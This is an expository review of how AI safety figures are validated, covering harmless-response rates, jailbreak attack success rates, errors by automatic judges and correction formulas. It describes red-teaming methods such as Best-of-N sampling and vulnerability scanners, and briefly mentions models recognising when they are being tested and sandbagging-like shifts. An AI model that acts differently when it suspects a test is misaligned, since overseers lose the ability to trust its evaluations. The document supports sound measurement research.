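# How Pressure to Publish and Release Lets Unvalidated AI Safety Measurements Through, and What Review and Audit Can Catch

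## What a safety number is and what it takes to validate one

A safety number is any published figure that someone offers as evidence of how safe or dangerous an AI model is. One common example is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Another is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get forbidden output that count as successful. Other safety numbers measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers publish safety numbers in system cards, the reports that come out with new models. Academics publish them to compare attacks and defences, and regulators have started to rely on test scores too.

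The tools that produce safety numbers can be wrong. Validating a tool means checking it against better evidence, such as the judgement of trained people, under the conditions in which others will use it. Researchers have measured how often this check is missing and how badly some tools err. People often blame publication deadlines and commercial release schedules for the missing checks, but that explanation rests more on inference than on measurement.

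### From construct to claim

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points. To produce that number, the company had to decide what counts as harmless, write requests, run the model on them, score the answers and average the scores. Readers then draw a conclusion about the model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in much the same way, as a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim.

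The construct is what the makers of a test want to measure, here harmlessness. It can't be observed directly, so they have to define it. Anthropic counts an answer as harmless if it does not facilitate the requested harm. Even a precise definition can be a bad one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical test that treats an answer as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The results would be worthless even if every answer were scored correctly under that rule. Real problems are less obvious. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which is deliberately conservative, flagged many answers of this type, including ones that discouraged drug use. Someone who works at a needle exchange might have judged them harmless.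 The makers can look for such problems by giving several outsiders the written definition and some borderline answers, and seeing whether they agree.

A prompt set has what psychologists call content validity if its prompts cover the subject and nothing else. Anthropic's prompts, for example, cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A set can also fail because some of its prompts don't belong. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreaks (methods for getting round a model's refusals), wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Chu and colleagues had concluded from those ten prompts that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded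 more than 80% of the time despite OpenAI's ban. A reviewer can catch this problem by reading the prompts against the policy, but not by running a significance test.

A test set can also leave things out. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single-message requests about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations, with another Claude model playing the user, it behaved appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points). Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first, though conversation length may not explain the whole gap because Anthropic scored the two tests differently.

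The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control software through which testers run a model, also affects the number. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of each conversation) and 99.53% with the near-final system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site. The failure rate fell from one answer in 19 to one in 213. Both runs left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also ran without system-level safeguards and used deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testers can address most of this problem by testing several configurations and stating which one each claim concerns.

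It does not cover evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis tied this recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. A check would have to compare what the model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it does not.

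Few teams can have people read thousands of answers for every release, so an AI model or classifier, called a judge, usually scores them instead. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) has several thousand prompts in six languages, and a separate model decides whether Grok assisted or refused. OpenAI used language models to decide whether GPT-5's answers were unsafe under its policies. A judge can miss harm or flag harm where there is none. Measuring how often it makes each error requires people to label a sample of the same answers.

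Scores on single answers then have to be combined into one figure, and the rule for combining them can affect that figure more than the model does. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful answer on each try. Over 392 tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 answers to each request for their attack on a Llama 2 model and reported a success rate of 89%. They reported 31% for a rival attack, which had only one answer to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack. They gave a small Llama 2 model each of the 160 prompts of Chu and colleagues fifty times, at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the prompts drew at least one answer that counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had found 31% with a single try, under a similar though not identical judge.

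Averaging over different kinds of prompt also hides differences between models. The leaderboard HELM Safety reports a single score per model for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items to test whether one trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain which model passed which item. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. A statistical model with three traits (for plain requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text) beat the best single-trait model in all five rounds, with an average prediction error of 0.258 against 0.322. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on what a model memorised in training. Even without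 the copyright items, separating plain requests from those inside a scenario improved prediction. Two models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore differ a good deal in the refusals that people care about. Two AI judges graded the responses, so the analysis includes any errors they made.

### What a claim needs behind it

Once the number exists, someone uses it to support a claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for this last step. It separates the measurement (15 of 20 olympiad problems correct) from its interpretation and from the claim it is used to support. It also sorts claims by whether they are about a criterion or a construct. A criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a textbook, can be measured directly, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, can only be measured indirectly. A claim needs more evidence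 the further its object is from what was measured.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, as their worked example. A claim about accuracy on questions of that kind needs content validity and also external validity, which means that the result carries over to other settings. Someone who claims that a high GPQA score predicts success in a doctoral exam must also show that the two are linked, which is criterion validity. A claim about general reasoning requires construct validity, the degree to which the score supports a claim about the construct, in this case general reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score.

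The framework separates claims about Fable 5.1 that sound alike. "The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of these prompts under this grading" adds little to the measurement. "People who ask this model for harmful help will rarely get it" depends on how closely the prompts and the harness resemble real use. "The model is safe" needs nearly every kind of support in the framework, including a defensible account of what safety is. The same test can support the first claim without supporting the third. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

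Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. Stewart and colleagues adopt the stricter view of Denny Borsboom and colleagues, that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On that view, HarmBench's single score fails as a measure of refusal, however it is used. Lissitz and Samuelsen, whom Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow, would keep a score with a vaguely defined construct if it reliably predicted something that matters. This more practical view seems the better fit for release decisions, but it requires whoever uses the number to show that it predicts something.

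### Reliability and agreement with other measures

Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, use LinkedIn's puzzle games as an everyday comparison. LinkedIn ranks players by speed and tells some of them that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. If a player finishes the sudoku in about four minutes every morning, that time is a reliable measurement, because repeating it gives much the same result. But it has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence, because it depends so much on practice and quick thumbs.

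A useful measure has to be reliable, but reliability is not enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out part of its subject. Agreement between raters is one form of reliability, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. The 0.73-point margin on Fable 5.1's score also concerns reliability. More prompts would narrow it but would not reduce any bias in the grader.

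One way to test a measure of something unobservable is to check which other measures it correlates with. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If sudoku speed measures intelligence, for example, fast players should also do well on other intelligence tests. Discriminant validity is the absence of agreement with measures of different things, such as typing speed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks to compare how the benchmarks rank the models. Refusal benchmarks often agreed only weakly with one another, and some pairs did not agree at all. This may reflect their makers' different ideas of refusal rather than a flaw in any one benchmark. Refusal benchmarks also did not agree with benchmarks for over-refusal (declining harmless requests), as discriminant validity requires, and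 models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, came out worse. In one typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. Anthropic reports BBQ accuracy for the model behind Fable 5.1 (100% on the ambiguous questions). It also reports a separate score for whether the model's errors lean towards stereotypes, which is a more direct measure of bias.

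Two tests can also agree because they share a tool. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that using an AI judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Agreement between two AI-judged tests is therefore weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a comparable standard to safety studies. To earn the top mark, a test of strategic deception has to distinguish it from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the researchers have to address other explanations such as memorisation.

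### Counting a judge's mistakes

Human labels allow a direct check on a judge. Take 100 answers from one model, half of them really harmful, and a judge that flags 60:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Really harmless | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that the judge does not flag, here 35 of 50, or 70%. The judge is right on 80 of the 100 answers, and it puts the attack success rate at 60% when the true rate is 50%.

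Suppose that a second model also gives 50 harmful answers in 100, and that the same judge flags 38 of those and 8 of the harmless ones. It is again right 80 times in 100, but the attack success rate comes out at 46%. Two equally unsafe models now look 14 points apart. The rates belong to an illustration by Chouldechova and colleagues, and the counts follow from them. In general:

expected attack success rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

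A judge's precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful. If the first judge grades a better-behaved model, with 50 harmful answers in 1,000, it flags 45 of the harmful answers and 285 of the harmless ones at the same recall and specificity. The reported failure rate is then 33% when the true rate is 5%, and precision drops from 75% to 14%. False flags can especially distort low failure rates like Fable 5.1's 5.33%. If the grader wrongly flagged three in every hundred harmless answers, those errors would make up more than half of that rate.

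### Validated for what, and for whom

A tool therefore has to be validated for each use. A judge that did well on one model's plain answers may do badly on another model's unusual ones. Chouldechova and colleagues report that two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful output, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A judge's errors can also differ between attacks, because some attacks add gibberish to the prompt, which may produce confused answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

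Whether a check is sufficient depends on who relies on the number. Paper authors mostly want to compare two attacks or two models. They can use an imperfect judge if its recall and specificity are the same for both and both get the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask authors to report a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack.

A developer deciding on a release needs to know the actual level of risk in the product that people will use. The judge's recall matters most here because a harmful answer it misses may never reach anyone who could fix the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues would require stronger evidence as the possible harm increases, up to independent replication for high-stakes claims.

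Regulators need figures that are comparable across companies and that track the risk itself. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and providers of those models have heavier duties. Refusal figures from xAI and Anthropic would not work for this classification, because each company uses its own prompts and grading.

A safety number is unvalidated if nobody has checked the tools behind it for the use in question, even if nobody has shown the number to be wrong. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a check took place. Anthropic's section on harmful requests gives margins of error for Fable 5.1's rates but no precision or recall for the grading, and it relies on an earlier model's card for much of the method. The 94.67% figure may be close to the truth, but readers cannot work out how close from that section.

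## How errors by automatic judges distort attack success rates

Researchers have checked the tools that measure attack success rates more closely than those behind any other safety measurement. Several teams have had people label answers that an automatic judge had scored, then counted the judge's mistakes. In some settings, the mistakes change which attack looks strongest or hide most of the benefit of a defence. In others, the best judges agree with people about nine times in ten. Much of the difference between these results comes from which answers the teams chose to label.

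### From refusal phrases to AI judges

Early jailbreak papers often counted an attack as a success if the answer did not open with a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but as Mu points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. Other teams used moderation classifiers, which estimate whether a text is harmful or toxic, not whether it helps with the request. They can therefore count a toxic but unhelpful answer as a success and miss a helpful answer that is polite.

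By early 2024, researchers had no common method for judging whether an attack had succeeded. The earlier papers listed in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used substring matching, GPT-4, specially trained classifiers or people. HarmBench came with its own classifier, a version of Llama 2 trained on data from GPT-4, and researchers still use this classifier widely. More recent papers tend to have a general chat model grade the answers against a written rubric.

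In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-examined a paper that had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4. That paper printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the answers in full, they found nothing usable about explosives. They then spent $2,500 to have five people rate 1,361 answers, produced with 17 jailbreaks on four models, from 0 (no help to the attacker) to 1.

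String matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale. A GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper overrated them by 0.21, while OpenAI's moderation tool underrated them by 0.16. String matching also got the order of the jailbreaks wrong, which a constant bias would not have done. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place jailbreaks higher when people found them less harmful. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help and then helps badly.

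The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its average bias was 0.01. Its developers ran this test themselves on their own prompts, but the HarmBench classifier, which other people built, did almost as well on the same labels.

Keyword rules can also understate the attack success rate. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a substring detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Whether such a rule inflates or deflates the rate depends on what it searches for and how the model phrases its answers.

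### The same answers under different judges

Some working security tools still use keyword rules. Garak, a popular open-source vulnerability scanner, sends batches of attack prompts to a model and reports a success rate for each type of attack. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) report in *When Scanners Lie* that 82% of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules. They collected about 23,000 answers from three models and scored each answer twice, with Garak's own judge and with the chat model Grok 4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those.

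Because disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a referee for the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges agreed with the referee 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. On requests for malware, the figures were 21% and 95%. The fixed rules did better in four categories, however. Replacing all of Garak's judges with Grok would have added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

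The referee agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 answers. That is decent support, but two chat models may make the same mistakes, so Grok's 89% could be too high.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models as judges against human labels. The test covered 596 answers from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier, each labelled by three annotators. The first two columns below are Gao's results, and the last is calculated from them and from Gao's counts of correctly flagged answers.

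| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate on the same 596 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A paper could thus have reported an attack success rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same answers, depending on the judge. The classifier missed about 7 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 52 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged only 3 but missed about 223 of the 270 harmful answers. Someone who looked only at its precision of 0.94 would have thought it the best of the four judges.

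The test suited the classifier, and the chat models were small ones that Gao had compressed to run on a single free graphics card and used with untuned prompts. Larger models can do much better. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 answers. The table is best read as a warning against using chat models as judges without checking them, since an author could not have known from the four models' names which one missed 94% of the harm.

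### What people found among the flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports much harsher results. It argues that developers validate judges on ordinary text and then use them on garbled output and unfamiliar models, and that some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than open violence.

To test this, the team ran five attacks on four open models using 100 of HarmBench's requests. One of the attacks was simply repeating the request. A small model fine-tuned to imitate StrongREJECT's ratings then flagged some of the answers, and people labelled only those. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers, and paid labellers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272. The total of 6,642 matches the ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*; the 6,442 in one passage of the preprint looks like an error.

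The labellers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model was complying, so malicious code that would never run still counted. Even on this broad definition, only 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so nearly four out of five flags in this sample were false. The preprint gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these appear to be swapped, because the counts give 22% harmful and the preprint also reports that answers became scarcer as the harm score rose.

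Schwinn and colleagues then gave four other judges a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 58% of Gemma 27B's answers to plain requests and on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have made the judges reliable. One of them, JailJudge, gives graded scores, and it scored a random harmful answer from the Llama model above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

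These errors changed the ranking of attacks. Papers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produces, and the Best-of-N attack can produce up to 10,000 per request. In the paper's opening comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but fell to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They also followed several attacks through successive refinements and found no consistent rise in the harm people saw in the answers.

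Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. One judge was right only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong, so the judges largely made the same mistakes. The five-model vote in Omni-SafetyBench did far better, but its human labels covered a proportional sample of all answers, including easy ones.

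The same difference limits what the coin-flip result can show. Because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, the sample left out nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers and a first judge flags 100 of them. A second judge that is right on 55 of those 100 and on 98% of the other 900 has an overall accuracy of about 94%, but its accuracy on the flagged answers is only 55%, close to a coin flip. The study also doesn't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it failed to flag.

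An attack success rate, however, is the share of answers that the judge flags. A judge can be 94% accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags.

### Why one judge gets such different marks

The style of an answer can change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles while keeping the content. Human annotators who did not see the original labels gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels. When the answers were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 14%. With these error rates, the reported attack success rate on this set falls from 55% to 39%, while the true rate stays at 50%.

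Llama Guard 3, by contrast, missed slightly fewer harmful answers when they were written as stories, but it wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Bullet points made all four judges in the study slightly more accurate. The set had only 50 harmful answers, so small changes may be noise, but 12 extra misses are hard to explain that way.

The HarmBench classifier appears in four of these studies, which allows a rough comparison:

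| Labelled answers | Study | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 596 answers from its own validation set | Gao | 90% |
| 400 answers to five attacks, refusals included | Mu | 88% |
| 100 answers, half harmful | Eiras and colleagues | 83% |
| The same 100 retold as stories | Eiras and colleagues | 75% |
| Flagged answers from Gemma 27B, half harmful | Schwinn and colleagues | 58% |
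| Flagged answers from Llama 3.1 8B, half harmful | Schwinn and colleagues | 45% |

The classifier was the same in every row. It did worse the more the answers differed from those its makers had used to validate it, and it did worst where another judge had already selected the confusing cases.

Mu's study contains the best evidence against calling automatic judges in general a "coin flip". Besides the 400 answers in the table, Mu tested six judges on 330 answers from a data set whose makers had removed all outright refusals. Only 73 of the 330 were real successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 78%. StrongREJECT's rubric was right on 93.0% and a newer judge, JADES, on 95.2%. Both break the decision into parts instead of asking for a single verdict. The judge from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, was right on 85.5%, but more than a third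 of its flags were false.

So ambiguous answers do not defeat every judge, but a judge's good result may depend on the language model that applies its rubric. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced the 330 answers, reports that StrongREJECT found only 25.71% of the successful attacks among them, while Mu's results imply that it found at least 74%. The most likely reason is that different language models applied the rubric. The name StrongREJECT identifies the instructions but not the model, and an author who runs those instructions on a new model has a new judge to validate.

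Overall accuracy can also hide weak spots in particular subjects. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teaming specialists labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks, and the automatic judges agreed with them on 89.0%. But the judges missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. The labellers were not biologists, and the sampling deliberately over-represented some outcomes, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, a missed success in biology could matter a great deal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found similar unevenness in other subjects. Chat models recognised violent content fairly well but were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

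### Correcting a reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can undo much of the distortion. The harmful answers that a judge correctly flags are a share of all its flags (its precision) and also a share of all the harm (its recall). Counting them both ways gives:

reported rate × precision = true rate × recall

and therefore:

reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

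Gao recommends that papers publish the reported rate multiplied by precision next to the raw rate, and Schwinn and colleagues use the same correction. By the first equation, this product equals the true rate times recall, so it leaves out the harm that the judge missed. This matters little for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, which caught 97% of the harm. The correction changes its reported rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction changes the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not help when recall is low.

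A precision figure also travels badly, because precision falls as harmful answers become rarer. Recall and specificity do not depend on the mix in this way, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build their correction on them. They use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test:

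true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

An invented example shows how much a judge's errors can distort attack success rates. The judge has a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.85, about as good as the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test. The attack's true success rate is 10% without a defence and 5% with it.

- Without the defence, the judge reports 0.97 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 23.2%.
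- With the defence, it reports 0.97 × 5% + 0.15 × 95% = 19.1%.

The defence halved the true attack success rate, from 10% to 5%, but the reported rate fell by less than a fifth, from 23.2% to 19.1%. Even a perfect defence would leave a reported rate of 15%, made up entirely of false flags. The formula recovers the true rates: (0.232 − 0.15) ÷ 0.82 = 10%, and (0.191 − 0.15) ÷ 0.82 = 5%.

The bias can go in either direction. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones, and that its two error rates determine where overstatement changes to understatement. The change comes at a true rate of 83% for the judge in the example, so nearly every realistic result is too high. For Gao's Qwen2.5-7B it comes at about 1%, so nearly every result is too low.

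Authors must estimate recall and specificity from human labels, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where recall was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, it took about 200 labelled answers to narrow the range for the true rate to less than ten points. Souly and colleagues bought 1,361 labelled answers, nearly seven times as many, for $2,500.

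Weak judges are harder to correct for. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, focuses on the formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the reported rate. The judge in the example has a J of 0.82, so an error of one point grows to 1.2 points. A judge that is right on 57% of a set in which half the responses are harmful, roughly the average in Schwinn and colleagues' study, has a J of 0.14. The same error then grows to seven points, which makes the correction nearly useless.

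Comparisons can also mislead if authors measure the judge's error rates on one model and apply them to all. Suppose the defence in the example also makes the model's answers stranger, which lowers the judge's specificity on them from 0.85 to 0.80. The reported rate with the defence is then 0.97 × 5% + 0.20 × 95%, or 23.9%, which is higher than without it. Correcting both figures with the old specificity gives 10% without the defence and 10.8% with it. The defence halves the true attack success rate, but both the reported and the corrected figures show a slight increase.

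Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, in a test of knowledge rather than safety. The judges' J differed widely between two models' answers to biology questions (0.09 against 0.38 for one judge). Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler advises labelling some answers from every model in a comparison and reporting J for each. The same reasoning applies when comparing attacks or defences.

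### When one flag in many tries is enough

All these formulas assume that each answer counts once. If an attack counts as a success when the judge flags any one of many tries, more tries make it more likely that a rare mistake by the judge will count as a success, just as they make it more likely that a rare failure by the model will appear.

If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the reported attack success rate is 1% with one try per request. With 100 tries, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000 tries, which Best-of-N may use, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce the same 63%.

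The calculation treats the judge's mistakes as independent. If they cluster on a few awkward requests, the figure will be lower, because many of the false flags will fall on the same requests. But no judge in the human-labelled studies has a false-flag rate close to as low as one in 10,000, and some of the mistakes are crude. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that in the 392-try test by Huang and colleagues, the judge flagged answers containing only control tokens until the team filtered them out.

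Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. They found that with Best-of-N, a single flag gives very little confidence that the model has produced anything harmful. Having a person read the flagged answers would be more direct and would need far fewer labels than having them read every answer, but it would not reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

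Some benchmark makers now decide what to publish based on the judge's error rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the engineering consortium MLCommons, covers eight open models. For each model, it reports an overall grade and the drop in acceptable answers between plain requests and the same requests under attack. Subtracting the two rates cancels the judge's false flags only if the judge errs equally often on plain and attacked answers. MLCommons withheld each model's results by type of harm because the judge's error rate was still above the consortium's target, and the margins of error it could have printed would have covered only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes.

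## How unchecked tools become standard through reuse and citation

Researchers usually reuse a judge, prompt set or classifier from earlier papers rather than build a new one, so a tool that had one narrow check, or none, can become the standard way to measure something. Three recent reviews indicate roughly how often such checks are missing.

### How often the checks are missing

The largest review, by Bean and colleagues, started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a screening by GPT-4o mini to 522, and a manual check to 445. Each of these introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

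Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, even though an author's argument that the design came closer to what users want could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something people disagree about, such as harmlessness.

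Only 8.1% of these benchmarks were about alignment, so the percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general. The reviewers' answers also depended partly on judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to make missing evidence rare.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, all of them safety benchmarks. They worked in batches until new batches stopped showing new patterns, after about 160 benchmarks, and then continued to 210 to make sure. They did not aim for a complete or random sample.

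Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks that their makers defined in advance, for instance with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of a risk that people already expect, and only two test for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 (34%) explicitly list the risks they cover, so users of the other 138 have to work out for themselves which risks are untested.

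Pass/fail rates are the main or only result in 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%). These rates don't show how bad a failure is or how often the situation comes up. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused similar shares of a benchmark's requests for sexual content (81%) and for content involving violence or extremism (85%). But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content came up between seven and eight times as often. Yu and colleagues estimate from this that users would get sexual content from the model nearly ten times as often as violent or extremist content. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

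Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative rather than precise. The counts also describe benchmark design, and a narrow benchmark may still give accurate scores for what it tests. Desai and colleagues come closer to testing the scores themselves by comparing model rankings. Of their 56 benchmarks, 39 were on safety. They dropped eight of the 56 because the scores no longer separated good models from average ones or because formatting problems had distorted them.

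The weak agreement among refusal benchmarks was part of a wider pattern. Rankings on different bias benchmarks often had correlations near zero or below, as did rankings on different benchmarks for detecting unsafe content. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with benchmarks of general ability than with others of their own kind, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with ability was largely negative. A gender bias test usually agreed better with the racial bias test from the same makers than with a gender bias test from different makers, although two tests that both measured gender bias should rank models similarly.

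As with refusal, the bias benchmarks could be well made and still disagree, since a concept like bias may have several parts. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024, so it is probably not specific to one generation. Still, choosing one of these benchmarks to stand for "bias" or "refusal" could change which model looks safest.

Checking a new test against an established one doesn't help much. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid. Agreement with an established benchmark then shows that the new one resembles it, including in any errors.

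### From one check to common practice

The HarmBench classifier shows how a narrow check can come to justify much wider use. It agrees well with human judgments on its developers' own validation set, but that set covers only certain models and attacks, and the kinds of answers those models gave at the time.

Other researchers then apply the classifier to new models and attacks, and cite the original paper as their reason for trusting it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a guide to documenting the use of AI judges, says researchers often assume that earlier studies have validated a judge and that the result carries over to new tasks without another check. It cites two earlier papers for this but gives no count, so the claim is an informed observation and not a measurement. The assumption can lead to large errors. The same classifier performed close to chance on the confusing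 answers that Schwinn and colleagues collected.

Once several papers have used a tool, later teams have a reason to keep using it, because results measured with different tools are hard to compare. Suppose one team reports an attack success rate of 53% against its defence, measured with the HarmBench classifier. A year later, a second team measures a new defence with a more accurate judge and gets 45%. The new defence may be better, but the change of judge alone could explain the whole difference, since the HarmBench classifier overstated the rate by eight points in Gao's test.

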